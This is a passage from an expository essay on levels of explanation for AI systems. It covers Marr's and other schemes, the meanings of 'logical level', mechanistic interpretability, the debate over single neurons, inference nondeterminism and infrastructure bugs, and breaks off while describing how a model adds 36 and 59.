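# Levels of explanation for artificial cognitive systems: implementation, algorithm and logic

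## What a level of explanation is, and what "logical level" means

An artificial cognitive system is a built system that perceives, infers, plans or decides, such as a language model, a robot controller or a program that scores credit applications. Some authors call it a "technical cognitive system". People ask for explanations of such systems for different reasons. An engineer wants to find a fault, a scientist wants to know how the system can do its task at all, and an applicant wants to know why the bank's program refused a loan. One answer may describe chips and stored numbers, another may describe a sequence of steps, and another may describe what the system represents and what follows from it. All of these answers can be true of the same machine at the same time.

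A level of explanation is one way of describing a system, in which certain elements count as explanatory and others are left out. The idea took its present form around 1980, when researchers in AI, neuroscience and philosophy proposed several schemes of levels, mostly to settle what a theory of an intelligent system should be about. Researchers now apply these schemes to neural networks, the kind of program behind language models, and disagree about which level explains best. Part of the disagreement is verbal, because authors use the words "symbolic", "computational" and above all "logical" in different senses.

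### One set of switches, described three times

Müller (2009), in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, uses a small set of switches to show what a change of level involves. Suppose that two wires lead into the set and one leads out, and that each wire carries either a high or a low voltage. In a physical description, the incoming voltages cause switches to open and close, and the positions of the switches determine the outgoing voltage. The outgoing voltage is high when exactly one of the incoming voltages is high, and low otherwise.

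A formal description treats every high voltage as a token of one type, written 1, and every low voltage as a token of another type, written 0. It records only which input tokens produce which output tokens. Engineers call any device with the resulting pattern an exclusive-or (XOR) gate, whether it is made of transistors or toothed wheels.

An interpretation also assigns meanings to the tokens. If 1 stands for "true" and 0 for "false", the gate computes the logical operation "one or the other, but not both". If 1 and 0 are binary digits, the gate adds them and leaves out the carry.

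| Input A | Input B | Output | As logic: "A or B, but not both" | As binary addition without the carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | false | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | true | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | true | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | false | 1 + 1 = 10; write 0, drop the carried 1 |

A device's physical behaviour limits how it can be interpreted. Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, says a device counts as an adder when its physical states can be mapped to numbers such that, whenever it goes into the state for *n* and then the state for *m*, this causes it to go into the state for *n* + *m*. The switches meet a version of this condition for addition without the carry, but no assignment of "true" and "false" to the voltages will make them an "and" gate.

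The condition still allows more than one logical description of the same device. If high voltage stands for "false" and low voltage for "true", the same switches compute a different operation, "A if and only if B", whose output is true exactly when the two inputs agree. The physics limits the logical description but doesn't determine it, so something else has to fix what the states stand for. For a chip, the designers' documents specify this. Nobody writes such a document for the inner states of a trained network, which is one reason people can argue over whether such a network has a single correct higher-level description.

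Philosophers also dispute whether the formal description needs any appeal to meaning. Müller quotes John Haugeland, who held that we can make sense of a computer as running a program only if we take its processor to respond to the program as meaningful. Müller answers with Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule, which requires understanding it, and acting in accordance with one. A vending machine takes coins and delivers a can without understanding any rule, and a computer likewise runs its program without understanding one. This answer seems right as an account of how the machine runs, but it is less helpful in explaining why these voltages and not others count as tokens of 1. Müller treats that as a separate problem and holds that it doesn't require an appeal to meaning either.

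### Marr's three levels

Most later authors start from the scheme of David Marr, who came to MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory to find out what the visual areas of the brain do. In *Vision*, Marr (1982) explains the scheme with the example of a supermarket cash register.

At the *computational level* the question is what the device does and why. The cash register adds, and Marr explains why by considering what shoppers expect. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and should add nothing to the price of anything else. The total should not depend on the order in which the goods reach the cashier, or on whether they are sorted into two piles and paid for separately. Buying an item and returning it for a refund should cost nothing overall. Marr concludes that these conditions define addition, and that addition is therefore the right operation. However, exclusive-or, applied digit by digit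 to prices in binary notation, also meets all of the conditions, and a shop that used it would charge nothing for two identical items. Defining addition takes one more condition, for instance that raising a price by one cent raises the total by one cent. This does not affect Marr's point that one can state and check such an argument without opening the machine.

The *algorithmic level* concerns how the machine adds. The designer has to choose a notation for the numbers and a procedure that works on it, such as Arabic numerals, which the machine adds from the right, carrying when a sum exceeds 9. The two choices are linked because each notation makes some operations easier than others. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Binary makes it easy to recognise powers of two but hard to recognise powers of ten, Arabic numerals do the reverse, and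 Roman numerals make multiplication very awkward. Zednik, in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), describes an algorithmic account as one that supplies the intermediate states through which a system passes between input and output.

The *implementation level* concerns the physical device. A child who adds two numbers on paper may be using the same algorithm as the wires and transistors of a cash register. Marr also describes a tic-tac-toe computer that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built out of Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set. It runs a more or less standard algorithm that cannot lose.

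The levels constrain one another only loosely, so Marr concluded that a given fact may need an explanation at one level and not at another. The afterimage that people see after staring at a light bulb mainly has a physical explanation. The Necker cube is a line drawing that appears to flip between two orientations as one looks at it. Part of the explanation must be a network of neurons with two stable states, but an account that left out the drawing's two possible three-dimensional interpretations would satisfy few people.

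The name "computational" is unfortunate, since this level concerns the task and not the computing. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing consciousness in AI systems, calls the name confusing and gives a simpler example. The goal is to sort a list of names, a sorting procedure achieves it, and Python code on a laptop or a person with index cards carries out the procedure. The paper also splits Marr's implementation level into three, because it considers a system's causal structure, an organism's functions and the organism's coupling with its environment too different to share one label.

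Marr's levels are perspectives on one system, not sizes of parts. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, contrast them with levels of organisation, which place a whole above its components. One can ask all three of Marr's questions about the entire cash register, and also about a single gate inside it. Bechtel and Shagrir also stress that the computational level involves the surroundings in which a system works. Their example is a brainstem network that helps to move the eyes. It turns signals that encode the eye's velocity into signals that encode its position, which amounts to mathematical integration. The neurons alone would not explain why the network integrates rather than multiplies. It integrates because the eye's change of position is the integral of its velocity, so the network's calculation mirrors a relation in the thing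 it controls.

McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, argues that Marr's scheme treats two kinds of change as one. A change of grain breaks a component into smaller ones. A change of context redescribes a component by its role in the whole, and this can happen with no change of grain. For example, an instruction to store a register's contents at some address may amount to "set the carry digit" at one point in a program and "add the new letter to this line of text" at another, though the parts are the same size both times. For McClamrock, the number of algorithmic levels depends on the system, since programs often run on top of other programs, and Marr's questions should be asked at each level. This suits artificial systems well. A language model is a network, the network runs as a program, and the program runs on chips, so anyone who asks for "the implementation" should say which they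 mean.

### Four other schemes

Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, proposed a longer list of levels in *The Knowledge Level* (1980). He begins with the levels computer engineers already use and gives the medium of each: electrons and magnetic domains at the device level, currents and voltages at the circuit level, bits at the logic level, and symbolic expressions at the program or symbol level. Above these levels, he adds the knowledge level, whose medium is knowledge. A description at this level treats the system as an agent that selects actions that, as far as it knows, lead to its goals. Each level has its own components and laws, so a programmer can ignore circuits, but each also reduces to the level below it.

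The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished semantic, syntactic (or symbolic) and physical (or biological) levels of explanation. Kersten, West and Brook give an example in *Leveling the Field*. If someone does badly on a memory test, a semantic explanation would cite the information the person failed to recall, and a syntactic one would cite the limits of the person's memory store. Pylyshyn separates the levels because some regularities can be seen only when described in the vocabulary of one particular level.

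The philosopher Dennett distinguishes three stances one can take towards a system such as a chess computer. One can consider its electronics (the physical stance) or how its makers meant it to work (the design stance). One can also treat it as if it had beliefs and desires and acted rationally on them (the intentional stance), as most people do when they play against it. Müller's scheme, which generalises the example of the switches, has a physical level of causes, a syntactical level of tokens and algorithms, and a symbolic level on which the tokens represent letters, numbers, images or concepts.

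| What the description answers | Marr | Newell | Pylyshyn | Dennett | Müller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the system is doing, or what its states are about | computational | knowledge | semantic | intentional stance | symbolic |
| By what procedure or organisation it works | algorithmic | symbol (program) | syntactic or symbolic | design stance | syntactical |
| What physically carries this out | implementation | logic, circuit, device | physical or biological | physical stance | physical |

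The rows match only roughly. *The Mode of Computing* (Pineda, 2019) pairs Newell's levels with Marr's in this way, and McClamrock pairs Pylyshyn's with Marr's. But "symbolic" belongs to the middle row for Pylyshyn and to the top row for Müller. Newell counts bits as hardware, whereas Müller's syntactical level begins with them. Marr's top level also includes an argument that the system computes the right thing, which Müller's symbolic level lacks.

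Marr, Newell and Pylyshyn differ more deeply over what kind of thing a level is. Kersten and colleagues read Marr's levels as ways of conducting an inquiry and Newell's as features of the world, with Pylyshyn's in between. Newell insisted that computer system levels are "not just a point of view". He argued that anyone can ignore how an object looks and consider only its mass, but no one can abstract from an arbitrary electronic circuit to a system of bits and gates, because only specially organised circuits have a logic level. If levels are ways of conducting an inquiry, one can apply all of them to any system and at worst get a poor answer. If they are features of the world, a trained network might lack a symbol level, and research would have to establish whether it has one. Pineda accepts Newell's machine levels but places the knowledge level entirely in the people who interpret the machine.

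### Three meanings of "logical level"

Müller uses "logical level" for the formal manipulation of tokens. He first calls this level "syntactical" and then, a few lines later, "logical". It includes algorithms and the order of the steps. Newell's logic level, with its bits and gates, is a narrow case of this usage. *The Expertise Level* (Fulbright, 2022) provides a broad case by counting logic circuits, registers and the symbols in programs as the "logical elements" of a computer, as opposed to its devices and electronic circuits.

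"Logical level" can also refer to relations of inference among the statements that a system represents. Suppose a credit-scoring program represents the rule that nobody with an income below a certain limit receives a loan, and also represents that a certain applicant's income is below the limit. These two statements imply that the applicant receives no loan, whether the program checks income first or last and whatever computer it runs on. Cabalar and Pearce come close to proposing a logical level in this sense in *Logic, Accountability and Design*. They look to applied logics to make AI systems accountable, because the reasoning of a logic-based system is, or should be, transparent, and an end user ought to be able to understand why a system decided as it did. But they present this as a point about method in applied logic, not as a theory of levels.

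Marr's computational level could also be called a "logical level". Marr summarizes it as covering the goal of the computation, why that goal is appropriate, and "the logic of the strategy" by which the device can reach it. "Logic" here means something like rationale. The shopping argument for addition is logic in this sense, and the cash register does not need to represent any part of it.

From here on, "logical level" has the inferential meaning. A description at this level specifies which states of a system stand for which truth values or statements, and what follows from what. It leaves out the physical parts and the order of steps. The text will make clear when an author instead uses the term to mean the manipulation of tokens or Marr's rationale.

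On this definition, the logical level differs from the algorithmic level even in a program built to reason. A theorem prover is a program that derives conclusions from premises by applying rules of inference, so each of its steps is an inference. But the order in which it tries the rules affects only how long it takes, not what the premises entail. Two provers with different search procedures can therefore share one logical description. The logical level also differs from Marr's computational level, since an account of the credit program's rules and their consequences can be complete and correct without addressing whether an income limit is a sensible way to choose borrowers.

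Keeping logic and procedure apart also helps avoid the common mistake of assuming that a system whose behaviour agrees with logic must be applying rules of inference to symbols. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) notes that this assumption is tempting in the case of human cognition, and argues against it with evidence from neural networks, which show similar behaviour. If the networks succeed through processes of another kind, a symbolic account is wrong as a description of the steps, though it may still be useful as an account of the problem the system solves.

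### Neural networks, and why knowing every weight is not enough

An artificial neural network consists of units, which are simple calculators, usually arranged in layers. A unit takes in numbers from the units before it, multiplies each by a *weight*, and adds up the products together with a fixed offset. It then passes the sum through a simple function, for example one that replaces negative results with zero. The number that comes out is the unit's *activation*, and it goes on to the next layer. A network with two such units between input and output can already compute exclusive-or. Let *x* and *y* be the inputs, each 0 or 1, and let max(0, *z*) stand for *z* or zero, whichever is larger:

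*h*₁ = max(0, *x* + *y*)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x* + *y* − 1)

output = *h*₁ − 2*h*₂

For the inputs 1 and 1, the two activations are 2 and 1, and the output is 2 − 2 = 0. For 0 and 1, they are 1 and 0, and the output is 1. At the implementation level, the network consists of six weights (five are 1 and one is −2) and an offset of −1. At the algorithmic level, it counts the ones, checks for a carry, and subtracts two if there is a carry. At the logical level, its output is true when exactly one input is true. The switches have the same logical description, but they need not contain anything that counts the ones.

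A person chose these weights to produce an exclusive-or. In a real network the weights come from training, and nobody decides what a particular weight is for. The developers start with more or less random weights and run the network on examples. A formula called the loss function measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and an automatic procedure then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. After very many repetitions, the network performs well.

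The developers of a language model know every weight and can repeat the calculation for any input. That would be enough to explain a network with seven parameters, but not one with billions, and the number of parameters is only one reason. Pineda describes how, in a network with distributed representations, one unit can contribute to several concepts and each concept draws on many units, so the parts cannot be matched one by one with meanings. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) relates this difficulty to Marr's levels. The size and depth of a network obscure both the purpose of individual weights and the procedure behind its decisions. Even the problem the model is solving may be unclear, although the developers specify the loss function. A loss function for predicting text contains nothing about arithmetic or chess, but a model may have to solve problems of both kinds to predict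 text well.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the most widely cited definition of epistemic opacity in 2009. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not, at that time, know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes such knowledge impossible. On this definition, the same program can be opaque to a loan applicant and clear to its programmer. Whether a process is opaque also depends on which elements count as relevant. If they are the weights and the arithmetic, a developer with the weight file has access to all of them, and the only obstacle is that no human can survey billions of multiplications. If someone asks why the network refused one applicant and accepted another, the relevant elements may be intermediate steps or represented statements, which the weight file does not list.

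In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) thinks that accounts in Humphreys' tradition focus too much on the person, whether on a lack of skill or on the limits of the human mind, and argues that some opacity in machine learning does not arise from these limitations. This is compatible with the relative definition, because opacity can be a person's ignorance and still be caused by the system. But it is a reason to doubt that better training for engineers would be enough.

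*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that not everyone accepts Marr's division and that neural networks make algorithm and implementation harder to distinguish. One can erase the program from an ordinary computer and still have the machine, but a trained network's weights are both its parts and the only record of its procedure.

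## Explaining a system by its parts, at the implementation level

The case for explaining a system by its parts starts from the claim that the parts cause its behaviour. When a credit program refuses a loan, the refusal results from some parts of a machine acting on others. A rule about incomes may describe the refusal correctly, but an engineer who wants a different outcome has to change a part. Predicting what the program will do with an application unlike any before it also takes some knowledge of what is inside. On this view, an explanation that leaves out the parts and their organisation may be true but of little use for changing or predicting what the system does.

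Philosophers of science developed the view mainly for biology, under the name "new mechanism". *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, by Rabiza, applies it to neural networks. XAI, or explainable AI, is the field that develops methods for making the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. A mechanism is a set of parts whose arrangement and interactions produce a phenomenon. In an image classifier, the parts include units, connections and layers, and their activities are the units' calculations. A part of one mechanism is often itself a mechanism with smaller parts. In practice, the analysis stops at components that researchers in a discipline consider unproblematic, so an explanation of an image classifier doesn't extend to the physics of electrons, although the classifier depends on them.

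In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that researchers should study complex trained networks as they would study organisms. The division of labour among a network's units emerges in training, so researchers have to discover it. Most methods in explainable AI don't attempt this. LIME, for example, fits a simple model to a classifier's behaviour around a single input and lists the features that counted most. A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to a rejected loan application that would have led to approval. Both can be helpful, but neither shows how the network gets from input to output.

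Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, a network that learned to match images with the text that accompanies them on the internet. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability testing would not have predicted this error, and a heat map that highlights the label shows only that the label mattered. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond to both images and written text, which makes the error easy to understand and anticipate. The same weakness would be dangerous in an airport scanner, which nobody can test on every possible image.

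### Finding the working parts

*Mechanistic interpretability* explains a neural network's behaviour by finding the internal parts that cause it. Its strategies come from the life sciences. Decomposition breaks a capacity into simpler capacities, or a system into components. Localisation assigns each simpler capacity to the component thought to carry it out. Intervention tests the assignment, for instance by removing the component and checking whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Some researchers also try recomposition, rebuilding the mechanism from what they have learned to see whether it works.

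Chris Olah and colleagues used these strategies on InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. For neurons in its first five convolutional layers, they generated images that activate each neuron as strongly as possible, and sorted the neurons into families by what the images showed, such as lines, colour contrasts or curves. They then traced the connections of the apparent curve detectors back towards the input. Simple filters feed detectors of rudimentary lines, which feed detectors of lines and early curves, which in turn feed the detectors of full curves. To check that these neurons respond to curves in general and not just to particular curved objects, the researchers tested them on artificial curves with different fills and colours, and the neurons still responded. One of the researchers also set the weights of a network by hand to follow the design they had inferred, and its responses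 closely resembled the original's.

This circuit has more than 50,000 parameters, yet Olah's group could describe its algorithm in a few sentences. The mechanists' finished explanation thus includes an account of the algorithm's steps, which belongs to the algorithmic level. Kästner and Crook accept this, since they want to describe the network's "functional organisation", not every parameter. The mechanist also identifies where each step occurs in the network, so that someone can change it there.

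Explaining a system by its parts may be impractical for large models. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already had 175 billion parameters. Kästner and Crook reply that a pattern may involve many parameters and recur many times, which reduces the work, and that findings about one model may transfer to others. They concede that the research is slow and expensive, and that it may be worthwhile only where the stakes are high.

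### The software and chips beneath the network

So far "implementation" has meant the weights and units, not the software and chips that run them. Olah, in an informal note on mechanistic interpretability, compares a network's parameters to a compiled program and its architecture to the processor that runs it. On this comparison, one has to explain the model by its weights and units. But the architecture is only a mathematical specification, which software running on physical chips has to carry out. Rabiza treats neurons as mathematical abstractions of components that ultimately belong to the hardware. That is true only loosely, because the same circuits on a chip calculate one unit after another, and no part of the chip is dedicated to a particular unit.

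Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define mechanistic interpretability as producing explanations that are "model-level", causal and falsifiable, and that refer to things really present in the network. Restricting explanations to the model makes sense for their purpose, but some behaviour has its cause outside the model.

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For each position it calculates a probability for every possible token, and a separate program then picks one. At a setting called temperature zero, this program always picks the most probable token, so the same question should always get the same answer, but in practice it often doesn't. Chips do thousands of calculations at once and might finish them in a different order each time. *Defeating Nondeterminism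 in LLM Inference*, a 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that this is not the main cause, although many engineers had blamed it. When the researchers ran one large matrix multiplication a thousand times on the same chip, every result was identical to the last bit.

Chips store numbers with a limited number of digits, so they round the result of each addition. With three digits, 1230 + 23.4 comes to 1250 rather than 1253.4. This rounding makes the order of additions matter. On an ordinary computer, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. To keep the chip fully occupied, the software splits up long sums differently for small batches than for large ones. The same request can therefore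 go through the same weights with its sums in a different order, depending on how many other people are using the service.

Thinking Machines tested this on a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. The researchers asked it a thousand times, at temperature zero, to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then diverged on Feynman's birthplace, with 992 giving it as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers rewrote the software so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch size, all thousand answers were identical. The rewritten software was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, it took 42 seconds to do a job that had taken 26.

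The weights alone cannot explain why the answers varied, since the weights never changed. But they do help to explain where the answers diverged, because tiny rounding differences can change the choice only where two tokens have almost equal probabilities, and the network gives "Queens" and "New York" almost equal probabilities at that point.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes more serious faults. In August and September 2025, users of the company's Claude models complained of poor answers, and Anthropic traced the complaints to three separate bugs in its infrastructure.

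One bug sent requests to the wrong servers. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to machines configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed its traffic increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Some users were affected much more than others, because after one request went to a wrong server, their later requests were likely to go there too. Engineers corrected the routing on 4 September.

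In another bug, a faulty setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare. A person who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer. The bug affected three models for four days to about a week, until engineers undid the change on 2 September.

The remaining bug is the best example of an explanation that has to go below the network. Two parts of the token-picking software ran at different numerical precision and could identify different tokens as most probable, so the software sometimes dropped the best token. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024. Its engineers removed it in late August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause, and this exposed a deeper fault in an operation that quickly finds the most probable tokens. For certain batch sizes, this operation returned completely wrong results.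 Whether the error appeared also depended on which operations ran before or after this one and on whether debugging tools were switched on. A small test program reproduced the error, giving correct results on ordinary processors and wrong ones on the specialised chips. The company confirmed the effect on one model, Haiku 3.5, and suspected it in two others. It then switched to an exact method.

Anthropic's usual evaluations had missed these problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Someone who examined only the network, for example by looking for the neurons behind the Thai greeting, would have missed the cause. But "hardware" is too simple a name for the cause, because a routing rule and a method for finding the largest of many numbers are procedures. As McClamrock would expect, what counts as implementation for the language model is an algorithm for the engineer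 who maintains the servers.

### What a single unit does

Explaining a network by its weights and units requires knowing what the units do. In a language model, each layer adds its results to a running list of numbers, the *residual stream*, which later layers take as input. Researchers mostly use "neuron" to mean a unit in one kind of layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP). When such a neuron fires, it adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. To learn what a neuron does, a researcher can collect the texts on which its activation is highest, work out which words its contribution makes more probable, or set its activation to zero and see what goes wrong.

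Anthropic (2023) explained that its researchers had given up on the neuron as the natural unit for human understanding because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The standard example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores the concepts in overlapping combinations of neurons. If so, the meaningful part is a direction, which is a particular pattern of activation across many neurons. Researchers look for these directions by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list.

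A direction's role can also be hard to determine. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single direction that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths when added to the model's activations. Hewitt also found pairs of directions that each steer the model well towards one task, but whose sum steers it towards an unrelated task. A change in behaviour after adding a direction is therefore weak evidence that the direction represents one thing.

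### The dispute over single neurons

In 2026 several groups returned to neurons as the unit of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that describing a language model's computation takes about as few neurons as autoencoder directions, which removes one reason for training an autoencoder. Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October, attracted the most attention. Cammarata, who had worked with Olah on InceptionV1, argues that researchers in the field, Cammarata included, misread their own evidence.

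Part of that evidence was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use. Cammarata reports that no later part of the network uses that combination. The confusing neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 had a different cause, the network's architecture. With ordinary improvements to the architecture and the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. In language models, a neuron that seems to have several functions usually started with one. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", a phrase that doesn't contain "iy".

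Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. These figures come from preliminary audits and depend on how far one looks into weak activations and on what one counts as a single job. Cammarata advises against relying on them too heavily.

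*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), reports firmer tests on a related model. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in these subnetworks, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Given only the description, a second model could distinguish passages that make the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues still say some neurons are genuinely mixed.

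In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, by examining what each neuron adds to the output. One neuron in a Llama model fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

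For these readings, Shone and Dunlap used a tool called the J-lens, which estimates how activity at an intermediate layer affects the final output by averaging over many positions in texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, note that some of those positions are very noisy and can spoil the average, and propose a corrected version. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

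*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* provides contrary evidence. It compares neurons with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, in the image classifier AlexNet, and finds that neurons give less complete and less interpretable explanations. Since AlexNet is an old design, Cammarata's point about architecture may explain this result. An objection in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) is harder to set aside. How clean a neuron looks depends on the prompts researchers try, but a main purpose of interpretability was to anticipate what models do in situations nobody tried.

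Some of the disagreement is over what it means to say that a unit has one meaning. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several standards, among them that the unit fires on a coherent set of inputs, that a short description fits it, and that it plays a single causal role. A unit can meet one standard and fail another, as the "John" neuron does. The causal role matters most to someone who wants to intervene, and the recent results on it are encouraging.

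An explanation by parts also has to be short enough to grasp. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if their prediction error may rise by at most 2.9%. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A circuit for one behaviour can be much smaller, because this count covers everything that goes into a prediction. But even if all 286,000 neurons had clear labels, the list alone would not explain why the model predicted a particular word.

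Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to decompose its models completely. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team now prioritises research that is more immediately useful for safety, as well as describing models at different levels of abstraction. Lindsey gives mostly practical reasons, such as the need to investigate misbehaviour in current models, so the change isn't evidence that decomposition has failed.

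### The microprocessor experiment

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a system whose parts were all known, the MOS 6502 processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors are connected, accurately enough to simulate it running old video games. Jonas and Kording treated the simulated chip as a brain and the start-up of three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as three kinds of behaviour.

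The chip is useful because textbooks already explain how it works. The processor fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it. The instruction may, for instance, cause an arithmetic unit to add the contents of two small stores, called registers. The arithmetic unit is made of adders, the adders of logic gates, and the gates of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods would lead anyone to this description.

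They removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. That leaves at most 385 whose removal stopped some games and not others. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, but this finding would probably not carry over to a fourth game, because the transistors implement simple functions such as addition that are not specific to any game. A researcher who knew nothing about processors might still conclude that one of them was a "Donkey Kong transistor".

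The other methods also produced results that looked like findings about brains:

| Method | What it found | What it missed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several "types", such as transistors that hold a stored state | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Comparing each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors with strong "tuning" to brightness | The tuned transistors examined have no direct role in setting brightness |
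| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms much like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Checking whether past activity in one region helps to predict another | Some real influences, such as that of the registers on the accumulator, which holds results | In one game, the accumulator's influence back on the registers |
| Reducing all activity to six underlying signals | Signals that match the clock and the switch between reading and writing memory | How the chip processes information |

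The brightness result is a warning for research on neurons, because labelling a neuron by the texts that make it fire relies on the same inference. Removing parts is a better test of cause, but the "Donkey Kong transistor" also passed that test. Neither method recovered the hierarchy from transistors to instructions.

Defenders of mechanistic interpretability can reply that networks allow better experiments. Kästner and Crook point out that researchers know a network's architecture, training data and weights, and can perform any experiment with complete access to the effects. Access alone doesn't support this reply, because Jonas and Kording had the same access to their simulated chip, whose wiring they also knew completely. The difference is that they ran only whole games on the chip, to match the situation of neuroscientists, who can't load a simple test program into a brain. They say they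 could have learned more from removing transistors if the chip had been repeating one mathematical operation.

Researchers who study networks can arrange that, and the work on curve detectors shows how it helps them. The artificial images differed in one respect at a time, and the handmade copy would very probably have behaved differently if the account of the circuit had been wrong. But to draw those images, the researchers first had to suspect that the neurons detect curves. Similarly, nobody would make the chip do only additions without suspecting that it contains an adder, and that suspicion comes from knowing what processors are for and how to add in binary. The experiment is therefore compatible with the claim that an explanation must name the parts if it is to guide an intervention. But it is evidence against the stronger claim that one can find the explanation by studying the parts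 alone, without any idea of the task or of the procedures that could accomplish it.

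## Explaining a system by its steps, at the algorithmic level

Anyone looking for the adder in Jonas and Kording's chip needs to know the steps of binary addition. Knowing them would help just as much with a chip made of different parts. Similarly, the same steps can describe how Marr's cash register adds and how a child adds on paper, even though descriptions of their parts would have almost nothing in common.

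Knowing a system's steps also helps to predict how it will handle untried inputs. Suppose a machine adds by the schoolbook method, but a fault makes it drop the carry. It will correctly give 87 for 36 + 51, but it will give 85 instead of 95 for 36 + 59. Someone who knows the steps and the fault can work out which other sums it will get wrong. Suppose another machine looks up its answers in a memorised list of all sums of two-digit numbers. It will match a working adder on every sum in the list but fail at 136 + 59. A description of its steps would distinguish it from the working adder, but no test on two-digit numbers would do so.

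### The training procedure and the steps a network learns

A programmer writes the steps of an ordinary program, whereas a language model acquires its algorithms in training, as *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* notes. "The network's algorithm" can therefore mean either the training procedure or the steps the trained network uses to add 36 and 59.

The training procedure is the same whether the network learns to add numbers or translate Finnish, so someone can understand the procedure fully without knowing how the network adds. The routine of multiplying and summing that runs the finished network is also the same for every task. An algorithmic explanation of addition has to describe the specific steps this network uses to add, which researchers can only discover by experiment.

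### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes "36+59=". A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), describes the method. The researchers trained a second network to reproduce the output of the model's MLP layers using 30 million "features", units that often respond to something a person can recognise. Only a few hundred features are active at any one token. The researchers then graphed how the active features influence one another and removed the features that had little effect on the answer.

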